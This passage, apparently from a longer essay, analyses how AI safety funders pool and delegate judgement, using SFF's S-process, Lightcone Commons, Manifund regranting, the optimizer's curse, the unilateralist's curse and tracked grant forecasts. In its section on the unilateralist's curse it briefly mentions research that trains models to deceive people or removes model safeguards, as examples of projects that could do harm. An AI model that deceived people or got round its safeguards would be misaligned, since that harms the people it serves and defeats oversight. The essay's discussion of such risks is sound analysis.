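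| Ben, theory | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, evaluations | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben, security | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Ana goes first.

| Turn | Evaluator | Choice | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Theory (10) | Evaluations (6) |
| 2 | Ben | Evaluations (9) | Security (8) |
| 3 | Ana | Theory (6) | Evaluations (5) |
| 4 | Ben | Security (8) | Evaluations (7) |
| 5 | Ana | Evaluations (5) | Theory (4) |
| 6 | Ben | Security (6) | Evaluations (5) |

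Each project ends up with $200,000. On turn 5, Ana pays for a step that Ben would otherwise have paid for, so he can give more to security. If the program had instead followed the average of the two sets of estimates, evaluations would have received $300,000, security $200,000 and theory $100,000. Theory gets more under turn-taking because Ana can fund it without persuading Ben.

A change in how much the funder trusts each evaluator may not change the result. If Ana had $200,000 and Ben $400,000, the result would be the same, because Ben would pay for the second step of evaluations. Theory would get less money only if Ana's share fell below $200,000.

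Exaggerating doesn't help either of them, because the program compares each evaluator's estimates only with that evaluator's other estimates. But leaving something out can help. If Ana pretended that evaluations were worthless, she would spend all her money on theory, and Ben would pay for both steps of evaluations. The total would rise from 29 to 32 by Ana's true estimates, but fall from 31 to 25 by Ben's.

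### What SFF's rounds show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its S-Process tends to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, twelve evaluators in three groups, called tracks, advised Jaan Tallinn on $34.3 million in grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each track gave to 88 projects, 33 of which received money from only one track. The other tracks didn't necessarily dislike those 33 projects, since evaluators stop adding money once they think a project has enough.

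SFF also averaged everyone's opinions to create a simulated evaluator, which allocated $3.6 million of the total. This evaluator gave nothing to 30 of the 33 projects, although some of them may already have had enough money by its standards.

The division of money among the tracks was very uneven.

| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12m | $15.0m | $2.5m |
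| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $14.0m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $1.8m | $0.6m |

Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator, so the differences probably reflect whom he trusted. Under the S-process, he doesn't need to know which interpretability project is best, but he still has the hard task of deciding who would know. A donor who can't judge a subject may also struggle to judge its experts.

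### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, opened the method to other donors in July 2026 through a platform that its chief executive describes in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). Each funder ranks evaluators, projects or both, and specifies when more money for one becomes no more useful than money for the next. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3 per cent, so $1 million of grants costs the funder $1.05 million. The largest donors pay lower fees.

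Habryka estimates that a funder needs about 50 hours to choose projects directly, 10 hours to choose evaluators they don't yet know, and as little as two or three hours with an evaluator they already trust. Funders can use the platform to read evaluators' arguments and watch their debates before choosing, and to simulate where their money would go before committing any.

Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants. The total may be well above Habryka's estimate, because Manifund expected in its November bulletin that the platform would give $45 million in 2026, when only one round was due to finish. It is too early to judge the evaluators' choices, because they were due to announce their recommendations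 only in late October.

A project that is about to run out of money may not be able to wait three months for the next funding round, so a funder can give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the project's award goes back into that person's budget. They can therefore keep making grants if later rounds support their choices, but will otherwise run out of money.

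SFF's similar "speculation grants" give a rough idea of how often early grantors and later evaluators agree. By the 2025 announcement, SFF's donors had paid about $6.7 million in these grants to projects in the round. Only $0.6 million, or 9 per cent, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended for the same projects. But applications normally needed a speculation grant to get full consideration, and evaluators knew about the grants, so the agreement may not have been independent.

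### Who pays for a project that several funders want?

Investors like to fund a company early because they get a larger share of it for their money. Donors have an incentive to wait, because if somebody else pays for a project they want, they can spend their own money on things only they care about.

Suppose two donors each have $100,000 and both want the same $100,000 project. Each thinks a dollar there does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to their own favourite cause, and neither values the other's favourite. In thousands of dollars given to their own favourite, the results are worth this much to them:

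| What happens | Value to donor A | Value to donor B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays everything | 150 | 250 |
| B pays everything | 250 | 150 |
| They split the cost equally | 200 | 200 |
| Both wait and nobody pays | 100 | 100 |

Each donor would rather pay than see the project fail, but does best if the other pays instead. Both may therefore wait for months, while the project's staff look for other jobs.

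Lightcone Commons divides the cost of a shared project in proportion to what each funder gives in that round:

funder's share = cost × funder's giving ÷ giving of all who want the project

If one funder gives $3 million in the round and another gives $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project that both want. If the smaller funder wants the project to have $150,000, they split the first $100,000 the same way, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000.

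This removes most of the reason to wait within a round, because a funder gains nothing by listing a project late. Every funder has to approve the final allocation, and anyone who then fails to pay can't take part again. Tallinn's conditional offer also makes it harder for other funders to let him pay for everything.

A selfish funder still has ways to pay less. The funder with $3 million could bring only $1 million to the round and give the rest elsewhere, which would cut its share of the project from $75,000 to $50,000. It could also leave the project off its list, as Ana did with evaluations. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the platform's evaluators says people can't game the system much without making it obvious. That may be true when everyone has to consider every project, but Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know, so an evaluator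 who leaves out a project strategically can look just like one who doesn't know the subject.

The rule also doesn't bind anyone outside the platform, so many small donors may still wait to see what Coefficient Giving funds. The problem is smaller for donors who care about the same things, because they lose little if one of them pays more than its share.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to 70 of the 115 listed grants, but in very different proportions. Moskovitz gave the research group Dovetail $1 million and Tallinn gave it $19,000, while Tallinn gave Atlas Computing nearly three times as much as Moskovitz did. If they had simply agreed on one budget, each would have missed part of what the other wanted to fund.

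### What regrantors chose

Regranting on Manifund is a simpler way to delegate because it doesn't involve a joint funding round. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects by June 2026, totaling $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, which many large funders would consider too small to investigate.

In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 regrantors spent about $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 88 projects. Only 25 of the projects had more than one regrantor, but they received nearly two thirds of the money. Regrantors therefore supported many different small projects but often agreed on the large ones. In February 2026, for example, five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI.

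Some of this overlap means little. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 of the $100,000 for a film about people gradually losing control to AI, and Austin Chen added the rest. Regrantors may also agree because they share advisers. Joel Becker, for example, gave $150,000 to a new research group in Sydney and wrote that colleagues had strongly influenced his opinion of it.

Manifund's records are weak evidence that regrantors find projects others miss. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that he said existing funders had overlooked. Two regrantors said Lightcone Infrastructure had trouble raising money from the usual sources, but SFF had already recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025. SFF had also recommended money for Forethought and for Sage Future, which makes AI Digest, a project four regrantors supported. So another major funder already knew about three of the regrantors' eight largest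 choices.

The smaller grants might look better by this test. A regrantor can pay for a student's trip to a conference within days, and no large foundation is likely to have considered the trip. To find out whether regrantors have an epistemic advantage, Manifund could record which projects other funders had rejected, which they had never seen, and how both groups later performed. A later grant from a large funder may not be a good measure of success, because it might show only that the regrantor could predict that funder's taste.

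### Finding projects instead of waiting for them

In active grantmaking, a funder looks for people to do work it wants done, as Coefficient does when it finds founders for needed organisations that don't yet exist. Nanda took a simpler approach and asked Forethought to apply for a grant.

A funder can propose projects that no single person knows enough to start. A grantmaker may see a gap after talking to fifty groups, while an engineer knows how to fill it but doesn't know that anyone would pay. A funder can also help a small project grow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, one of the field's main training programmes. One success is little evidence of how many such grants fail. A funder that asks people to carry out its ideas can also make the field more uniform.

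Active grantmaking protects a minority judgement only if the grantmaker has the authority to act on it. A specialist who has to convince a busy chief executive faces Hayek's problem again, because much of what the specialist knows about a founder can't be conveyed in a memo. A funder could give each specialist a small budget to spend without approval, and keep its usual process for larger grants.

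### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy protected minority views in another way, at a much larger scale. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained that the organisation would put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that animals' suffering matters as much as people's. Open Philanthropy used the idea mainly to divide money between causes, but a funder could apply it to different beliefs about AI safety.

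Suppose a funder's staff think there is an 80 per cent chance that experiments on current models will lead to safe AI, and a 20 per cent chance that only theory can succeed. In the first case, a dollar of empirical work does 1 unit of good and a dollar of theory does none. In the second, a dollar of theory does 10 units and a dollar of empirical work does none.

| How the funder decides | Empirical work | Theory |
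|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Highest expected value, constant returns | 0% | 100% |
| In proportion to each view's probability | 80% | 20% |
| Highest expected value, logarithmic returns | 29% | 71% |

Deciding by vote ignores the minority, who might be right about something very important. If returns are constant, an expected-value calculation gives all the money to a view that the staff consider unlikely. Dividing the money in proportion to probability avoids both extremes, but it gives up nearly half the expected good if the estimates are correct and returns don't fall.

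Diversifying therefore makes most sense when returns fall quickly or when the funder has little confidence in figures such as the 10. Both are common in AI safety. Karnofsky also argued that working in several areas gives a funder knowledge and staff it can use if its opinions change. A theory team with a protected budget could keep learning even when most colleagues thought its work was hopeless.

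The central managers still have to decide which worldviews deserve a budget. They may leave out one that nobody on the staff holds, and a team with guaranteed money may keep spending after the case for its work has weakened. A time limit on each budget would help if it were long enough for the research to show results.

### Favouritism

People with private knowledge of a project often have friends there or work there themselves. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, serves as one of its evaluators and leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which raises money from the same donors. SFF recommended about $3.7 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2026. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, manages two funds that planned to contribute about $2 million each to the platform's first round. Such people may be among the best informed in the field, but, like the medical reviewers Li studied, they could judge work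 close to their own well and also favour it.

In a more reassuring case from SFF's 2025 figures, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, but only $46,000 of it came from the Main Track, where the institute's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator. The rest came from the Freedom Track. Even if evaluators don't assess their own organisations, though, two of them could still favour each other's.

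A funder that refuses every grant with a conflict of interest loses some good projects. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme received 654 applications and funded 42. It rejected some ideas because of complicated conflicts, and others because it couldn't investigate them deeply enough. Disclosure is a less restrictive precaution. When Lauren Mangla gave a regrant to Lightcone Infrastructure, she disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

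The 2 per cent fee rewards evaluators for attracting funders, who may prefer a persuasive writer to a more accurate one. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, and Habryka suggests at least 60 to 80 hours of work for a first round. The fee is the same whichever projects the evaluator chooses, so it doesn't encourage favours to any one applicant.

### Uneven quality

SFF asked evaluators to spend about 30 hours on its 2026 main round, which had more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz often spent much longer than the suggested time and still felt he didn't have enough. He says that evaluators spent much of their time returning to applications they had little to say about, and that the process was breaking down.

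Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to stay within the subjects they know. Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside his main interests. This puts the epistemic advantage proposal into practice, but some subjects may have no expert, which is also a weakness of specialisation among institutions. If seven evaluators each considered a random quarter of the applications, about 13 per cent would be missed by all of them. That share would be higher if all seven preferred the same quarter.

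One enthusiast's support can also be enough to fund a bad project, as it can with the Villum Foundation's awards. Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto, which protects unpopular ideas but leaves the field exposed to the unilateralist's curse if a project could do serious harm. SFF lets evaluators publicly object to a grant without blocking it. Evaluators objected to two of the 88 grants in 2025. One of these, a $667,000 grant to the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, went ahead despite two objections.

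### Accountability

Unlike Hayek's shipper, a grant evaluator usually doesn't lose money on a bad decision. The main penalty is that funders may send less money through that evaluator next time, and they can do this fairly only if they know what happened to earlier grants. On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. Outsiders may see much less, because funders and evaluators can decide whether to publish their grants and rankings, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Evaluators can also use pseudonyms, and three of SFF's twelve evaluators chose to remain anonymous in 2025.

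An anonymous evaluator can reject a friend's project without losing the friend. But a donor new to the field can't easily compare evaluators whose past choices are hidden. SFF could help without naming anyone, because the S-process records evaluators' estimates before and after they discuss the projects. Researchers could use these records to measure how much the estimates converge, then check after several years whether the earlier or the later ones were more accurate.

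## How can an institution tell an advantage from overconfidence?

A funder that backs an area its peers avoid usually has to do so years before anyone can check the results. Until then, an institution that knows more than its peers looks much like one that only thinks it does, because both fund work that others consider unpromising and can explain why.

### The case for betting against consensus

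Holden Karnofsky defended such bets in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as they do for much of the profit in venture capital. On average, a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths does as much good as one that is certain to prevent 500. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should therefore accept many failures if the successes are large enough. Karnofsky's examples include Katharine McCormick, who funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders neglected it.

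Karnofsky thought that a funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea with both has probably attracted money already. But he thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with him.

Karnofsky wanted funders to rely on deep knowledge of a field, either their own or that of someone they had good reason to trust, instead of expert agreement. The person who knew a cause best would largely decide its grants, after considering the best and worst plausible outcomes. Funders also had to understand one another. Karnofsky warned that a funder with superficial knowledge who looks for exciting, neglected projects will tend to pick ones that others rejected for good reasons. So his argument for ignoring consensus assumes that the funder has something close to an epistemic advantage.

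The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps most of this but is more cautious in places. Coefficient looks for people with strong records and won't fund a project if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. Staff forecast each grant's chances and track the results. Coefficient also suspects its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

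Karnofsky admitted that a hits-based funder will often look overconfident and might actually be overconfident. He distinguished his approach from arrogance by its honesty about uncertainty and its serious study of opposing arguments. A funder can have both of these good habits and still be wrong. Some of his other advice makes mistakes harder to catch. He wanted few people to make each decision, did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and was willing to rely on advice from friends who shared his outlook. He proposed safeguards, such as disclosing friendships and consulting staff without those friendships, but outsiders can't easily tell how well these work.

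### Counting the hits

Critics of hits-based giving asked how often its bets pay off. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford worried that a funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random, and that the famous successes might just be the ones people remember. Hurford offered to pay for a study of ten large aid organisations, five that took big risks and five that relied on evidence. Two people would rank 40 of the organisations' grants without knowing which organisation had made each one. The plan failed in August 2017 because most of the largest foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist seldom went back before 2000.

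Coefficient now lists three hits of its own. It supported the movement to allow more housing in American cities, campaigns that won pledges from more than 2,700 companies to stop using cages for hens, and David Baker's work on protein design before he won a Nobel Prize. It also lists disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives. None of these examples comes from AI safety, and Coefficient doesn't say how many comparable bets it made.

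Even a complete count of hits would reveal little about a small funder's skill. Suppose 10 per cent of a skilled funder's grants are hits and 5 per cent of an unskilled funder's are, and each makes 20 grants. The skilled funder will have one hit or none 39 per cent of the time, and the unskilled funder will have two or more 26 per cent of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder with no bias at all will still tend to overrate its favourite area. Suppose a foundation scores twenty research areas. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes an independent error of the same typical size:

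score = true value + error

The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking area will score about 2.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from error, so on average half of the winner's lead does too, and the area is worth only about 1.3. This overestimate is called the optimizer's curse.

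To correct for it, the foundation can multiply every score by a number, a, that brings the scores as close as possible to the true values. If the true values have variance σ² and the errors have variance τ², the average squared difference between the corrected scores and the true values is:

a²(σ² + τ²) − 2aσ² + σ²

This is smallest when:

a = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here a is one half, which turns 2.6 into 1.3. If the areas' average value isn't 0, the foundation should shrink each score towards that average rather than towards 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the curse in 2006, proposed this correction. The shrinkage factor a is the square of the correlation between scores and true values, so this is the same adjustment investors should make to an analyst's forecasts.

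The disappointment grows with the number of options. In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, when all the options are equally good, the winner falls short of its score by about 0.85 standard deviations of the errors in the scores with three options, and by about two with thirty. The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, admitted that a faulty simulation had made them underestimate it in such cases. With three options whose true values were 1 apart, the average disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22.

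If the errors are equally large everywhere, shrinking the scores doesn't change their order. But it can still change the decision when the foundation compares its favourite area with one that people understand better. Suppose many funders have studied a consensus area and established that it is worth 1.6. That area looks much worse than one that scores 2.6, but it is probably better.

Correcting the estimates can change the ranking when some options are harder to judge than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied charity programmes and 15 speculative ones. The speculative programmes were no better or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme ranked first 93 per cent of the time, yet choosing the best-looking well-studied programme instead saved nearly twice as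 many lives. After correction, a speculative programme needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a well-studied one. Theoretical AI safety research probably resembles the speculative group, so a foundation that isn't expert in theory should be especially suspicious of a theory proposal that looks wonderful.

Overconfidence undermines the correction, because a funder sees its scores but not the errors in them. If the foundation with twenty areas thinks the standard deviation of its errors is 0.5 when it is actually 1, it will attribute the rest of the variation to real differences between areas. It will then shrink the top score only to 2.3, although the area is worth 1.3.

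Hits-based giving has a partial defence. As titotal notes, the curse is weaker when a few options are far better than the rest, because an extremely high score is then more likely to be accurate. Karnofsky believed philanthropy was like this. But the curse is worse when a few errors are enormous, and a list of scores can look the same in both cases.

### When one funder's mistake is enough

Shrinking its own estimates won't protect a funder from the unilateralist's curse, which concerns projects that could do harm and that any one of several funders can start. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such projects go ahead too often even if every funder is unbiased and wants only the common good. If N funders judge a harmful project independently and each has a probability p of wrongly approving it, then:

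chance that it goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five funders and a 10 per cent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 41 per cent. Requiring more approvals lowers the risk, but it also blocks good projects. The last column of the table is based on each funder having a 60 per cent chance of approving a good project.

| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
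|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8% | 91% |
| Three | 1% | 68% |
| Five | 0.001% | 8% |

In this example, requiring a second approval removes most of the danger and has little downside. Requiring all five funders to agree lets one mistaken pessimist stop a good project, which Bostrom and colleagues count as the same curse in reverse.

Funders who can't consult one another can still be more careful if each asks what the project is probably worth assuming every other funder has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the projects' values and the funders' errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and the projects' average value is 0. A funder acting alone should then approve any project with an estimate above 0. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

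In safety research, the curse applies mainly to projects whose harm other funders can't undo. A team might publish a way to remove a model's safeguards, release a model it trained to deceive people, or discover a training method that makes AI more powerful. Richard Ngo, for example, worries that Resolution's automated researchers could speed up AI development. Political campaigns can also do lasting damage. Coefficient's example is a badly run campaign that sets back its own cause.

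Most failed research bets are less serious. If the theory foundation spends $10 million on theorems that prove useless, the field loses what the money and the researchers' time could have achieved elsewhere. Other funders can carry on as before, and they may learn from the failure if the foundation publishes it. One supporter should be enough for a project like this, because funders' independent mistakes then make the research more varied without making it dangerous.

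One programme can include both kinds of project. For example, a funder could decide on its own to support experiments on how models learn to deceive, but consult its peers before the research team releases the models. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. They agreed on guidelines the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California.

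### Deferring to peers

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations follow a "principle of conformity" and act alone less often. They can pool their evidence, adjust their beliefs in light of others' opinions, or keep their beliefs but let the group decide how to act.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might have done harm in the past, since people who defied their contemporaries brought about a lot of progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes much further, arguing that people already conform too much. It mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures. Both sides rely on selected examples, and nobody seems to have a representative list of people who ignored their peers.

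A commenter on the essay points out that the curse assumes everyone has the same goals. If a funder turns down a project because the funder has different goals, its refusal is little evidence of whether the project would work. Another commenter argues that a group's agreement is weak evidence unless its members think for themselves.

How far a funder should move its beliefs towards its peers' depends on how accurate the funder is and how independent the peers are. Suppose the foundation gives an area a score of 2 and five peers each give it 0, the average for all areas. The areas' true values and the peers' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the foundation's best estimate of the area's value.

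| What the foundation takes into account | If its own errors have a standard deviation of 1 | If they have a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own score | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Five peers who all relied on one assessment | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Five peers who judged independently | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A foundation with a real advantage should still listen to its peers, but it can give their views less weight, especially if most of those peers copied one another in an information cascade.

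A foundation's grants needn't follow the same rule as its beliefs. In the earlier example of ten teams with two unrelated approaches, the best split put four teams on the approach that was less likely to work. A foundation can agree with everyone else that theory is the less promising approach and still fund it because too few others are funding it. Conversely, a foundation convinced that a risky method should be public may still be right to withhold it if most of its peers object.

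Funders can also protect independent thinking by recording their opinions before they hear anyone else's. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future, combined independent votes with discussion to choose its grants in early 2019, according to *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations*. If a funder also published its original scores, others could see what it thought before it deferred to anyone.

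### Recorded forecasts

An institution can test its judgement by writing down predictions about its grants and checking them later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 such predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The predictions covered all its causes, not only AI safety.

The staff were fairly well calibrated, which means that events they considered 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were only eight.

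A forecaster needs more than good calibration to show an epistemic advantage. Someone who gives every event a 50 per cent chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, without knowing anything about them. A forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score reflects both qualities and is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50 per cent gives 0.25.

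Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217. Its resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between forecasts and outcomes, at the top of the plausible range for medical reviewers. However, many of the predictions were about milestones such as hiring staff, which a grantmaker can foresee without knowing whether the research is valuable. Staff made most of the predictions within seconds or minutes and usually scored their own. Prieto thinks more effort might improve the resolution but isn't sure it would be worth the time.

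To tell whether an institution has an epistemic advantage, its forecasts have to be compared with other people's forecasts of the same events. GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, has started posting some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as described in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). It had also scored 198 of its 660 forecasts and found that it was slightly too optimistic about things it thought likely. A safety funder could post similar questions about its grants and see whether its specialists did better than outsiders.

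These tests work badly for distant outcomes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old forecasts of events ten or more years ahead were often too vague to judge. The theory foundation would do better to predict something nearer and more definite, such as whether a team will prove a particular theorem within two years or whether an AI lab will use the result within four. The first prediction would test its knowledge of mathematics, while the second would be somewhat better evidence of its judgement about safety.

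### Blind ratings and rejected proposals

Outside raters could score the foundation's proposals without knowing its opinion. If the raters are as accurate as its staff and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the shrinkage factor, which is the share of an area's apparent lead that the foundation should believe. With a correlation of 0.5, it should believe half. Raters with the same teachers and friends as the staff will make some of the same mistakes, which raises the correlation. If half of the error variance were shared, the correlation would rise to 0.75, and the foundation would believe three quarters of the lead when it should believe half.

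The foundation needs results from finished projects to find out whether its staff judge better than outsiders. It could pair these projects and ask experts to choose the better one in each pair without knowing who had funded either. It would then check how often its staff had preferred the winner before the work began. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the foundation would need about 150 pairs for a good chance of distinguishing their skill from chance. Few small funders make that many grants, but their staff could also rate proposals that other funders are considering.

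Any funder can also compare the projects it supported with those it rejected that found money elsewhere. If the rejected projects did as well, its choices may have added little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because rejected projects that found another funder were probably better than those that didn't. A funder can reduce this problem by focusing on proposals it narrowly accepted or rejected.

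At least one safety funder's grants have had an outside review. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used public information to investigate what the fund's early grantees had achieved. This avoided having grantmakers assess their own grants, but it depended on one person's judgement and covered only applicants who had received grants. A fuller version stayed private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. A funder could avoid that harm by publishing only the totals.

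### A reason why others don't know

All these tests take time, but even before it makes a grant, a funder should be able to name what it knows about the project and explain why other funders don't know it or can't use it. "We have thought about this more carefully" is a poor answer, because overconfident people believe it too. Evan Hubinger had a better answer, because he had mentored Jesse Hoogland and other funders had not. An AI lab can point to its unreleased models, although its commercial interests may affect what it concludes from them.

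The funder should then ask those who turned the project down why they did so. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023), a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, warns that there is sometimes a reason nobody else is funding a fairly well-known project. For instance, another grantmaker may have heard complaints about the applicant or seen an earlier version of the project fail.

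If the theory foundation learns that two other funders rejected a proposal because nobody on their staff could follow the proofs, it has good reason to trust its own mathematicians, who know something the others don't. But if the other funders understood the proofs and doubted that the theorem would apply to real AI systems, the foundation's knowledge of mathematics is no reason to overrule them.
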